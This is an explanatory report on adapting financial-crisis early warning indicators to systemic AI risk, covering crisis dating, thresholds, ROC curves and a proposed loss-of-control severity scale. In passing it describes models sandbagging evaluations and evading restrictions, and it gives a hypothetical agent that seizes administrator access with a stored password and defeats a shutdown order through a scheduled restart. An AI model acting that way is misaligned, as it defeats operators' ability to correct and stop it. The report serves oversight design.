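# Designing early warning indicators for systemic AI risk using financial crisis research

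## What early warning indicators are and why they are proposed for AI

An early warning indicator is a measurement that tends to behave unusually before a harmful event, early enough for someone to act. Economists have built such indicators for financial crises since the 1990s. They take a series of figures, such as a country's exports, choose a threshold, and treat any reading beyond it as a signal that a crisis may follow within a stated period. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998), an influential early example, set that period at 24 months. More recently, a few researchers have proposed similar indicators for artificial intelligence, hoping to give developers and governments some notice before AI causes large-scale harm.

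### Financial crises and how they build up

A currency crisis starts when investors sell a country's currency because they expect it to lose value. Either the currency falls sharply, or the authorities defend its value by spending foreign reserves, raising interest rates steeply or restricting cross-border flows of money. In a systemic banking crisis, depositors and other lenders withdraw their money from banks, or seem likely to, and either the banks stop paying out or the government steps in with large-scale loans and capital. Claessens and Kose note in *Financial Crises*, a survey written at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that a formula can identify a currency crisis from data on exchange rates and reserves, whereas identifying a banking crisis usually takes judgment.

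Banking and currency crises often occur together, which economists call a twin crisis. Reinhart and Kaminsky (1999) found in *The Twin Crises* that trouble in the banks typically came first and that the currency's fall then made it worse. This can happen, for example, when a bank has borrowed in dollars and lent in pesos, because its debt in pesos grows whenever the peso falls.

Banking crises tend to have a recognisable run-up. Credit grows quickly, often after a government has loosened financial rules or foreign money has poured in. Borrowers spend the credit on houses, land or shares, and prices rise. The higher prices make borrowers and banks look richer, so they can borrow more and buy more of the same assets. Lenders competing for business also relax their standards. Then a fairly small shock pushes prices down a little. Institutions that relied on short-term funding struggle to renew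 it, so they sell assets to raise cash. Their sales push prices down further, which forces more sales.

How a boom is financed seems to matter a great deal. When the internet share bubble of the late 1990s burst, the wider economy suffered little because banks had not financed much of it. Claessens and Kose contrast this with figures for 40 countries around the 2008 crisis. Of the 23 that had booms in both real estate and credit, 21 went on to a financial crisis or a severe drop in growth. Of the seven that had a real estate boom without a credit boom, only two had a systemic crisis. The comparison is rough, since the first count includes severe drops in growth and the second does not, and all 40 countries went through the same global crisis. Still, it helps explain why so many financial indicators track credit.

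Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009), in *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, divide the causes of a crisis in two. The vulnerability is the underlying weakness that makes a crisis possible, and the trigger is the shock that sets it off. Their examples include these:

| Crisis | Vulnerability | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1994 | Short-term government debt owed abroad or in foreign currency | Tighter US monetary policy; political shocks |
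| Thailand, 1997 | Companies' foreign debts; finance companies' heavy exposure to property | Worsening terms of trade; falling asset prices |
| Finland, Norway and Sweden, 1988–91 | Credit and house price booms; thinly capitalised banks; deregulation without stronger supervision | Tighter monetary policy; collapse of trade with the Soviet bloc; falling exchange rates |
| United States, 2007 | Credit and house price boom; weak regulation that let debt build up | Collapse of the subprime mortgage market |

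The triggers in the right-hand column vary widely, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that almost any event can serve as one. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict the next crisis, and that early warning should focus mostly on the vulnerabilities without which a crisis is unlikely. They also want alarms about imminent danger, since governments will never remove every weakness. Focusing on vulnerabilities is sensible, but a vulnerability can persist for years before a trigger arrives, and during those years the people who raised the alarm look wrong. Meanwhile, the remedies are unpopular because homeowners like rising house prices and banks do not like holding more capital.

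### Four possible outcomes

How well an indicator works depends on four counts. Suppose an economist follows 20 countries for 20 years and divides each country's record into two-year periods, which gives 200 periods. At the start of each period, the economist checks whether the indicator is above its threshold, and at the end, whether a crisis occurred. Suppose also that crises occurred in 20 of the periods.

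| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Correct alarm: 12 | False alarm: 18 |
| No signal | Missed crisis: 8 | Correct silence: 162 |

This indicator was right 174 times out of 200, or 87% of the time, but an indicator that never gave a signal would have been right 90% of the time. Separate results for crises and calm periods are more useful than overall accuracy. The indicator caught 12 of the 20 crises and gave a false alarm in only a tenth of the calm periods. Yet 18 of its 30 alarms were false, because calm periods are so much more common than crises.

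A lower threshold would catch more crises but raise more false alarms. For example, it might catch 16 crises and raise 54 false alarms. Kaminsky and colleagues chose their thresholds to balance missed crises against false alarms, and anyone designing a monitoring system for AI would have to make the same choice.

### From Mexico to macroprudential policy

The Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crises of 1997 made early warning a priority in economic research. Most crises in emerging economies at that time involved foreign investors suddenly withdrawing their money, so economists mainly designed their models to detect such withdrawals. The IMF had a further reason to care about these crises, as Ghosh and colleagues admit, because the affected countries come to it for loans.

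The global crisis of 2008 came after nearly a decade of relative calm and centred on the financial sectors of rich countries. Many commentators had noticed how fast US house prices were rising, but fewer had understood how investment banks and other lightly regulated lenders, which had borrowed heavily, could turn a fairly minor problem in subprime mortgages into a worldwide crisis. On this account, people failed more at working out how damage would spread than at seeing the vulnerability. The IMF's *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2010) gives a similar diagnosis: policymakers recognised afterwards that nobody had combined the earlier danger signs into a warning that anyone could act on. In late 2008 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF and the new Financial Stability Board to develop a joint Early Warning Exercise in time for the IMF's 2009 annual meetings.

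Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. After the crisis, governments put more weight on macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, because the system can be fragile even when each firm looks healthy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board to issue warnings, recommend remedies, follow up on both, and help develop a shared "risk dashboard" of indicators. Basel III, the international agreement on bank rules that followed the crisis, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold when risks build up and may use when losses come. The buffer's usual reference point is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private credit, as a share of national output, is above its long-run trend.

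Research on financial early warning has grown substantially since then. In *A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance*, Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia (2023) collected 616 articles published from 1976 to early 2023. They found that more than 90% appeared after 2006 and that publication tended to rise after major crises. The review included topics such as company bankruptcy, so its count overstates the literature on whole-economy crises. The timing is still consistent with economists' tendency to study the most recent crisis. Claessens and Kose warn that early warning tools can quickly become obsolete as financial structures change.

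### What "systemic risk" means for AI

In EU financial law, systemic risk is "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU's internal market. The failure of one bank counts only if the damage could spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this idea through the academic literature, where a much-cited definition contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with that of its individual parts.

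The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

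Hacker and colleagues think this is the wrong approach. Decades of research on finance located systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties it to the properties of single models, and only the most advanced ones. The rules could therefore miss a small model used in critical infrastructure but cover a huge one that few people rely on. This objection is strong for failures that spread from one user to another, but weaker for loss of control over an AI system, because what a system can do directly affects whether anyone could stop it. *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble, available on the European Commission's AI Act site, addresses loss of control. It includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, and lists a model's autonomy, reach and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic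 risk.

A wider definition covers both concerns. Under this definition, systemic AI risk is the risk of harm from AI that spreads through society or many connected systems, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This stretches the financial term, because loss of control could begin with one system at one company, without any chain of failing institutions. It is included because the consequences would spread beyond that company. But a definition this broad is too vague to measure, a criticism Hacker and colleagues make of loose uses of "systemic risk" in general. An indicator needs a more definite target, so it helps to separate three kinds of harm.

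Loss of control is the first risk, and finance offers the least guidance on it. The vulnerability would be some combination of highly capable systems, broad permissions and weak human oversight. The trigger might be a single deployment or a single change to a model already in use. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence in their records of what their models can do and how often those models evade restrictions.

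Failure that spreads through shared AI systems is much more like a banking crisis. Hacker and colleagues describe one model underlying hundreds of applications, so that a single fault distorts decisions in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Separate models can also fail together if their developers trained them on similar data. For example, financial firms using such models might all sell in the same week. These failures can happen even when the models are not especially advanced and follow their instructions. The risk depends on who relies on which systems and whether they have an alternative.

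Dependence on AI builds up slowly, with no obvious moment of crisis. An agency or company hands one task after another to AI systems, its staff lose practice, and the old way of doing the work disappears. Each step may be reasonable when taken. The process is more like a credit boom than a crash, and it likewise makes later shocks worse, because an organisation that cannot work without a system will hesitate to switch it off even when it has good reason to. Dependence may therefore be worth tracking both as a harm in itself and as a vulnerability that contributes to the other two harms.

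### Why researchers want monitoring for AI

Most safety testing of AI looks at one model at a time. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. Leading companies have also published their own policies, with thresholds for particular capabilities. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sees two gaps in these arrangements. A worrying finding may never reach anyone responsible for acting on it, and nobody has good tools for managing risk that builds up across several companies. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak discovered on one company's system might work on similar systems elsewhere before any company had finished its own review.

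Two further circumstances make monitoring more urgent as of December 2026. Companies often use their most capable models internally before release, but the rules mostly apply at release. Mehta notes that neither of the US agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents has the authority to require them. Tests have also become harder to trust, because researchers have shown that advanced models can deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated. A reassuring result from one test is therefore weak evidence, which is a reason to track several kinds of measurement over time.

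Mehta proposes an early warning and response system for frontier AI modelled on Basel III. It builds on a 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, under which people who discover a danger would report it to a coordinator, who would pass it to those able to defend against it. Hacker and colleagues also draw on finance, but mainly to define systemic risk. The suggestion from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) is more modest and does not draw on finance. It would combine triggers based on a model's capabilities with safety benchmark results when assessing systemic risk.

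Mehta calls the position of AI governance "structurally analogous" to that of banking before 2008. The two positions do share the two gaps, but this cannot show that any particular AI measurement would rise before a disaster. Mehta's paper sketches exercises for checking the design and leaves the measures to be calibrated in a pilot. Financial economists can compare their indicators with a long list of past crises, but there are no past cases of loss of control to enter in the "crisis follows" column of the table.

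## Deciding which event an indicator should warn of

Testing an early warning indicator requires a dated list of the events it should have warned of. The dates determine which signals count as correct. For example, two widely used lists of banking crises disagree on whether a British crisis began in 1973 or 1974. Suppose an indicator gave a signal for Britain in 1970, and its designers allow three years for a crisis to follow. The signal would be correct according to the list that uses 1973 but a false alarm according to the other.

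### Currency crises: a formula with a movable line

*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes how Kaminsky and colleagues defined a currency crisis. For each month, they calculated an index, which is a weighted average of the percentage fall in a country's currency and the percentage fall in its foreign reserves. The weights make the two parts equally variable so that the more volatile one doesn't dominate. A crisis occurs when the index is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically stray from the mean.

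Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, gives the index as a formula:

pressure = % change in exchange rate − (σ<sub>e</sub> / σ<sub>r</sub>) × % change in reserves

Here the exchange rate is the price of a dollar (or, for some countries, a German mark) in local currency, so it rises when the currency weakens. The symbols σ<sub>e</sub> and σ<sub>r</sub> are the standard deviations of the monthly changes in the exchange rate and reserves. Suppose they are 2% and 4%, which gives reserves a weight of one half. In a month when the dollar's price rises 3% and reserves fall 10%, the index is 3 + (0.5 × 10) = 8. If the index has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.8, a threshold of three standard deviations is 8.4, so this month does not count as a crisis. Edison used 2.5 standard deviations instead, partly because this identified more crises, but called the choice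 "somewhat arbitrary". That lowers the threshold to 7.0, so the same month counts as a crisis.

Because central banks spend reserves to defend a currency, including them lets the index pick up failed attacks as well as successful ones. During hyperinflation, a currency can halve in value without anyone regarding it as a new crisis, and such months would raise the country's average so much that later crises would go undetected. Edison therefore calculated a separate index for periods in which inflation over the previous six months had exceeded 150%.

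Other economists used different definitions. Frankel and Saravelos (2010), in *Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?*, describe one that requires a depreciation of more than 25% that is also well above the previous year's rate, and ignores reserves. Another sets the threshold at two standard deviations. A formula at least lets other researchers see how the event was defined and try a different definition.

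### Banking crises: three lists

Researchers disagree more about banking crises, because they have mostly had to work from written accounts. Reinhart and Rogoff compiled their list from accounts of bank runs, failures and bailouts. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor combined several earlier lists and consulted experts on each country. *Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) added a test based on bank share prices. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) compared the three lists across the 858 country-years they all cover, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

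| List | Share of country-years in which a crisis began | British crises |
|---|---|---|
| Baron, Verner and Xiong | 3.5% | 1973, 1991, 2008 |
| Jordà, Schularick and Taylor | 2.8% | 1974, 1991, 2007 |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 3.0% | Adds 1984 and 1995 |

These percentages correspond to roughly 30, 24 and 26 crises, so the longest list has about a quarter more than the shortest. Some of the gap arises because Jordà and colleagues count the 2008 crisis and the eurozone crisis of 2010–11 as one event for European countries, while Baron and colleagues count them as two. The extra British crises matter more for testing, because an indicator that gave no warning in the early 1980s missed a crisis by Reinhart and Rogoff's list but was correct by the other two lists.

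Baron and colleagues tried to replace judgment with rules. They count a crisis if bank shares fall by more than 30% from their peak and bank failures are widespread, meaning that one of the five largest banks fails or failures exceed the normal number by more than five. They also count a panic, in which lenders suddenly withdraw money from a large part of the banking system, even if bank shares don't fall that far. When they applied these rules to 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, they added 27 crises that were missing from six earlier lists and removed 53 that at least one of those lists included. Reinhart and Rogoff's list had included 44 of the removed episodes.

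Some of the removed crises seem to have been mistakes. For Germany in 1977, Reinhart and Rogoff reported only that giro institutions had problems. Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual banking trouble in newspapers of the time, and bank shares had fallen by just 11.7%. Italy's supposed crisis of 1935 had passed from list to list through three publications. The real crisis had begun in 1930, and the only bank to fail in 1935 was one the state had nationalised years earlier.

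A market test has drawbacks too. Testing an indicator based on bank share prices against this list would partly mean testing share prices against themselves. The starting date also depends on what the compiler counts as the beginning of a crisis. In crises with a panic, bank shares had typically fallen by 30% about seven months before the panic began. An indicator that rose during those months would look early if the list dated crises by panics, but late if it dated them by the fall in bank shares. Baron and colleagues accept that there is no single correct definition of a banking crisis. Baron and Dieckelmann (2021), in *Historical Banking Crises*, built a database that also records causes, timelines and policy responses, so researchers can study how severe a crisis was as well as whether it happened.

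Testing is still useful even though the lists disagree. Greenwood and colleagues repeated their analysis of credit and asset price booms with the other two lists and got similar results. An indicator that works on only one list deserves much less trust than one that works on all three.

### Broad and narrow events

The crisis of 2008 led to an argument about how broad the event should be. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, treated severity as not directly observable and estimated it for 107 countries from changes during 2008 in national output, the stock market, the country's credit rating and the exchange rate. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Only the size of the earlier rise in the stock market was a robust predictor. They thought this boded badly for early warning, because they had attempted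 the easier half of the task. They already knew when the crisis had happened and only had to explain which countries it hit hardest.

Bussière and Mulder (2010), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, suspected that part of the problem was using an index that mixed falling stock markets with falling currencies. The two can have different causes, so such an index may have no consistent predictor. They looked only at pressure on currencies in 21 countries from September to December 2008, and applied their 1999 model without re-estimating it. The model uses short-term debt relative to reserves, the current account deficit, and the earlier rise in the currency's real value. Its ranking of countries moderately resembled the actual one, although it placed Russia, the second hardest hit, nineteenth.

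*Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2010) used seven measures of severity, six of them single measures based mainly on output growth, and still found few reliable predictors. Replacing a composite with a single measure is therefore not enough. But output growth is itself broad, since almost any economic problem can reduce it, and none of the seven measures isolated pressure on the currency. Frankel and Saravelos measured outcomes separately, including currency falls and losses of reserves, and found that countries with larger reserves in 2007 generally did better. The separate measures may explain their success, but they suggested a different reason, that their data ran into early 2009, when the crisis was still spreading. However, Rose and Spiegel's update also covered 2009 and found no consistent effect of reserves.

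The evidence moderately favours narrow events, at least for currencies, but a narrow event can still be the wrong one to warn of. Baron and colleagues found that panics without a large fall in bank shares had no measurable effect on later output or credit, while large falls in bank shares without a panic preceded substantial losses of both. Defining a banking crisis as a panic would therefore have given a clear, datable event, but one that included harmless episodes and left out many damaging ones.

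### Testing AI indicators without a past catastrophe

No catastrophic loss of control over AI has happened, so nobody can calculate what share of such catastrophes an indicator would have warned of. Every signal so far would count as a false alarm, so an indicator that never gave a signal would have a perfect record. Designers have to test indicators against something else, and what they learn depends on which test they choose.

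Lesser incidents are the closest thing to a real record. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might delete a company's files against instructions. If such incidents are common enough, researchers can count an indicator's correct and false alarms. This can show that a measurement rises before incidents of that kind, but not that it would rise before a catastrophe, which might develop differently. A list of incidents drawn from news reports would probably include too many conspicuous events and too few quiet ones. Baron and colleagues think that older lists of financial crises have this bias, with too many minor panics and too few quiet bank losses. The list of AI incidents would also grow as more people used AI, even if each system became safer, so researchers need to know how much AI was being used when the incidents occurred.

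A near miss is an event in which a safeguard or luck prevented harm. Near misses resemble the failed currency attacks in Edison's index, and they give researchers more cases for learning how often systems attempt something dangerous and which safeguards stop them. They cannot show what would have happened if the safeguard had failed. A fall in their number may mean that systems are behaving better or that staff are noticing fewer near misses.

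Staged tests give researchers more control. They can give a model an opportunity to disable its monitoring in a simulated office, repeat this hundreds of times, and measure how often and how quickly a warning system detects that the model has done so. Because they know what happened in each run, they can count both missed cases and false alarms. But they choose how often the opportunity arises, so the results give little evidence of how often it arises in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently outside it.

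Experts can write scenarios for events that nobody has seen. If ten specialists each describe a path to loss of control, designers can check whether each path would change at least one indicator. This is a good test of coverage, but it cannot establish how likely any path is, and the specialists may all overlook the same one.

Other industries with rare disasters, such as aviation and nuclear power, can offer methods for investigating accidents and persuading staff to report mistakes, but their accident rates and thresholds do not carry over to AI. Even within finance, it is uncertain whether a model will work on new cases of the same kind of crisis. Bussière and Mulder applied theirs to a group of European countries outside the original sample. It did well for a few, including Lithuania and the Czech Republic, but predicted too much pressure for the rest.

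### A severity scale for loss of control

"Loss of control" is too broad to date. One way to make it usable is to divide it into steps that an investigator could confirm from records, such as these:

| Level | Observable event | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system attempts an action that its operators have prohibited, and a safeguard blocks it | First attempt in the logs |
| 2 | The system completes a prohibited action, and staff contain it with ordinary controls | First completed action |
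| 3 | An authorised order to stop or restrict the system fails, but staff regain control within 72 hours | First failed order |
| 4 | Staff still lack control after 72 hours, or the system is running on computers they cannot reach | End of the 72 hours, or first activity on those computers |
| 5 | No company or government has a working means of stopping the system | Last failed attempt to stop it, as confirmed by outside investigators |

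Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. On 3 March it tries to give itself administrator access, and a filter blocks the request. On 5 March it finds a stored password and uses it to get the access. On 6 March engineers order it to shut down, but a task it had scheduled restarts it. They disconnect the servers the next morning, and it stops. The event reached level 1 on 3 March, level 2 on 5 March and level 3 on 6 March. An indicator that gave a signal on 4 March would have warned of level 3 two days ahead, but would have been a day too late for level 1. Its designers therefore have to state in advance which level it is meant to predict.

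The 72-hour limit is as arbitrary as Edison's 2.5 standard deviations. Researchers should repeat their tests with 24 hours and with a week, and distrust an indicator that works with only one of these limits. If one faulty update causes failures at 200 companies, it makes sense to record one event and note the number of companies. Recording 200 events would make a single success or failure of the indicator look like 200. The people who assign the levels should not see the indicator's readings, and should publish their evidence so that others can catch errors like the one over Italy's 1935 crisis.

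A harder problem is that levels 3 to 5 mostly depend on someone trying to stop the system. In Japan in the early 1990s, most major banks were thought to be near insolvency, but lenient regulators and expected state guarantees prevented a panic until 1997. Control over an AI system could likewise disappear some time before anyone tests it. Companies could reduce this gap by scheduling shutdown drills and recording each failure as a level 3 event. Investigators would then have a date for the event and would know that the problem began after the last successful drill.

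Levels 1 and 2 are likely to supply most of the cases for statistical tests, while level 5 has none. Researchers can start to check whether the lower levels help predict the higher ones once they have recorded enough level 3 events. If those events occur mainly at companies with many earlier level 2 events, the lower levels are useful as a warning. If they occur just as often at companies with few, either the lower levels measure a different problem or those companies have been failing to notice their level 2 events.

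## Setting the alarm threshold when both kinds of error are costly

Once researchers have a dated list of events, they can choose the reading at which an indicator should raise an alarm. The best balance between false alarms and missed crises depends on how well the indicator separates dangerous periods from calm ones and how much harm each kind of error does. The earliest method used only the first of these factors.

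### The signals method

Kaminsky and colleagues introduced the signals method for currency crises, and Edison sets out its steps. The researcher picks a variable that economic theory links to crises, such as exports, and usually converts it to a percentage change over 12 months. This removes seasonal swings and makes countries easier to compare. The researcher then ranks all of a country's readings and sets the threshold at a percentile of that ranking. For exports, a signal might be any month in the worst 10% of the country's history.

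The percentile is the same for every country, but the value behind it differs. Edison gives these values for the worst 10% of months:

| Threshold | Thailand | Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss of reserves | 9.2% | 22.2% | 49.5% |
| Annual fall in exports | 4.5% | 0.8% | 6.5% |

A 25% loss of reserves would therefore be a signal in Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico. Using one percentile lets researchers pool the countries, which they have to do because crises are rare. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, explains in *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) that no single country has had enough crises to set a threshold with any statistical confidence. ("EWIs" are early warning indicators.)

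Percentile thresholds would work poorly for AI measurements that keep rising. If a company's models score higher on a test every quarter, the latest score is always in the top 10% of the company's history, and the alarm never stops. A measurement that can also fall, such as the rate of improvement, would suit the method better. Edison similarly uses the distance from trend for the real exchange rate, which compares currencies after adjusting for prices.

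The next step is to try a range of thresholds. For each one, the researcher counts correct alarms, false alarms, missed crises and correct silences across all the countries, and calculates

noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / true alarm rate

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate (the share of calm periods with a signal) divided by the true alarm rate (the share of pre-crisis periods with one). An indicator that signaled at random would have a ratio of about 1. Edison tried thresholds that put between 10% and 20% of readings in the danger range and kept the one with the lowest ratio.

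The last step is to combine the indicators into one score. Berg and Pattillo describe a composite by Kaminsky that adds up the indicators giving signals, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. Berg and Pattillo's own estimates of that ratio were 0.25 for the real exchange rate and 0.60 for export growth, so the weights would be 4 and about 1.7. A country with only these two signals would score about 5.7. Kaminsky then estimated the chance of a crisis from how often one had followed each score within 24 months.

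### Why a low ratio can go with many missed crises

The invented example of 200 periods and 20 crises from the start of the report shows the weakness of this method. The table adds a very strict threshold and one so low that the indicator always gives a signal.

| Threshold | Crises caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | True alarm rate | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
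| Very strict | 2 | 1 | 10% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| Strict | 12 | 18 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Loose | 16 | 54 | 80% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Always signals | 20 | 180 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The very strict threshold has by far the best ratio but misses 18 of the 20 crises. A threshold that readings rarely cross can get an excellent ratio if the few signals it produces are mostly right.

Edison's results seem to show this tendency. For most variables, the search selected 10%, the strictest threshold it allowed. Over 25 years, or 300 months, that threshold gives only 30 signals. A country with four crises in that period has 96 pre-crisis months, so even if every signal fell in one of those months, more than two thirds of them would have no signal. Edison also checked how many crises had at least one signal in the preceding 24 months. The real exchange rate ranked first on the noise-to-signal ratio but fifteenth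 by this measure.

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, report a sharper contrast for banking crises. Central bank lending to the public sector, as a share of GDP, had a ratio of 0.52 and gave a signal before 23% of the crises. National output had almost the same ratio, 0.54, but gave a signal before 90%. Some of this gap arises because they measured output monthly and lending annually, so output had more chances to cross its threshold. Still, the ratios alone would make the two indicators look equally useful.

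BIS deals with the problem by considering only thresholds that would have caught at least two thirds of past crises. It chooses the one with the lowest ratio and calls readings beyond it red. For a second threshold, amber, the requirement is at least 90%. In the example, the two-thirds rule would eliminate both strict thresholds and leave the loose one. The rule is sensible, although two thirds and 90% are themselves judgments about how many missed crises are tolerable. BIS also advises against giving much weight to whether an indicator is just above or just below its threshold, since the best threshold can shift by a few percentage points when researchers change the details of their method.

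Requiring an indicator to signal before 66% of crises does not mean that a crisis will follow 66% of its signals. The loose threshold in the example catches 80% of crises, but a crisis follows only 16 of its 70 signals, or 23%.

### The ROC curve

Another way to avoid the problem is to look at all thresholds together. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The name comes from the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War (BIS, *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC*, 2014).

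In the example, the curve starts at the corner where the indicator never signals. It climbs steeply to a 60% true alarm rate at a 10% false alarm rate, then rises more slowly to 80% at 30%, and ends at the opposite corner, where the indicator always signals. The steep part comes first because the most extreme readings occur mainly before crises. As the threshold falls, more readings from calm periods cross it, so each extra crisis caught comes with more false alarms.

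Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.80. This means that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm period about 80% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect indicator gives 1.

The curve also shows that minimising the noise-to-signal ratio can lead to a poor threshold, one at which the indicator hardly ever gives a signal. The ratio at any point on the curve is one divided by the slope of a straight line from the starting corner to that point. If the curve keeps flattening, that line is steepest, and the ratio lowest, at the start.

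AUC lets researchers compare indicators without knowing how harmful a crisis or a false alarm would be. However, it averages performance over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Two indicators can both have an AUC of 0.80 even though one performs well at strict thresholds and the other at loose ones. When missing a disaster would be much worse than raising a false alarm, performance at loose thresholds matters far more, and an indicator with a high AUC could still perform badly there.

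### Adding the costs

To choose a point on the curve, a policymaker has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more crisis. In the example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches four more crises and adds 36 false alarms, or nine for each additional crisis caught. The move makes sense if acting before one crisis prevents more harm than responding to nine false alarms causes.

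Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, turn this into a general rule. Let p be the probability of a crisis, R the cost of acting, C the cost of a crisis and e the fraction of that cost that action prevents. The payoffs are:

| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | −C |
| Action | −R | −(1 − e)C − R |

A policymaker who acts on an alarm before a crisis ends up better off by eC − R than one who did nothing. Acting on a false alarm loses R. If the policymaker acts on every alarm, the average gain per period over never acting is

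gain = p × true alarm rate × (eC − R) − (1 − p) × false alarm rate × R

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. This is worthwhile as long as the first term grows faster than the second, so the best threshold is the one at which they grow equally:

slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − p) / p) × R / (eC − R)

The slope is how much the true alarm rate rises for each unit increase in the false alarm rate. If crises are rare or action is expensive, the right-hand side is large and the best threshold is strict, on the steep part of the curve. If a crisis would be very damaging, the best threshold is loose. The formula assumes that eC is greater than R, because otherwise acting would be a mistake even if a crisis were certain.

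More simply, a policymaker should act whenever the chance of a crisis, given everything known, is above R / (eC). The slope at any threshold is how many times more common a reading at that level is before a crisis than in a calm period. Multiplying the slope by the ordinary odds of a crisis, p / (1 − p), gives the odds of a crisis given that reading. At the best threshold those odds are R / (eC − R), which corresponds to a probability of R / (eC).

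In this version, analysts estimate the chance of a crisis, and whoever is responsible for acting decides how high that chance must be before they act. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* similarly treats setting the threshold as a separate part of an early warning model, based on the decision-maker's preferences.

The rule also covers an indicator with no predictive value. Such an indicator has a diagonal ROC curve, so no threshold is better than another, and the policymaker should either always act or never act. Always acting is better if R is less than p × e × C. Drehmann and Juselius compare always acting to a minimum standard, such as a capital requirement that applies to banks in good times and bad.

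The costs of missed crises and false alarms are hard to estimate, even for banking. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation in which realistic values led to a wide range of preferences, from a policymaker who cared almost entirely about missed crises to one who cared almost entirely about false alarms. They therefore prefer AUC for comparing indicators, but someone who has to act on an alarm still needs a threshold.

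### When is it reasonable to do nothing?

Greenwood and colleagues applied this reasoning to past financial crises. They defined a "red zone" in which growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of their sample for business credit and the top third for share prices. Then they varied both cut-offs. For each share of crises caught, they found the highest possible share of non-crisis years with no signal in the three years before. They call the resulting curve the policy possibility frontier, and it is essentially the ROC curve with the horizontal axis reversed and the two axes swapped. The original red zone caught 40% of crises, and 89% of non-crisis years had no signal in the three years before. Looser cut-offs caught 80% of crises, but only 52% of non-crisis years had no preceding signal.

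They then combined business and household data, and assumed that a crisis had a 4% chance of starting in any year and would cost 150% of a year's national output. The cost is so high because output usually fails to return to its earlier path. They considered a forceful action, such as a large increase in bank capital requirements, that would make a crisis 30% less severe but lower output by 1% for two years if no crisis came. In this case, the best threshold would catch 68% of crises. They concluded that a government should act once the chance of a crisis within three years rises above 31%.

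That last figure is probably higher than the chance of a crisis needed to justify action. It is the share of all signals at the best threshold that were followed by a crisis, so it averages strong signals with weak ones. On the assumptions above, action prevents a loss of 45% of a year's output if a crisis comes and wastes 2% if it does not. Action would therefore break even if the chance of a crisis in the coming year were 2 / 47, or about 4%, which is roughly 12% over three years.

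Greenwood and colleagues also asked how harmful false alarms would have to be to justify doing nothing, meaning a threshold that catches at most a tenth of crises. They found that doing nothing would be justified only if the same action reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2%, instead of 30%, which they consider almost implausible.

This is a strong argument for sometimes acting, because the conclusion would hold even if the 30% estimate were several times too high. It is a weaker guide to when to act. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous estimates of the benefits or costs of different actions. They also note that output was fairly normal after red zones that weren't followed by a crisis, and take this as a hint that false alarms do little economic damage. But their comparison doesn't separate booms in which governments acted from those in which they did nothing,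 so it provides little evidence about the cost of acting.

### Early enough, and steady enough

These calculations are of little use if the alarm comes too late. Drehmann and Juselius want a signal at least a year before a banking crisis, because data arrive late, policymakers usually watch a trend for some time before responding, and banks have a year to comply once a regulator raises the countercyclical capital buffer. They also don't want the signal more than about five years ahead, because a government that restricts a popular boom too early will struggle to keep its policy in place.

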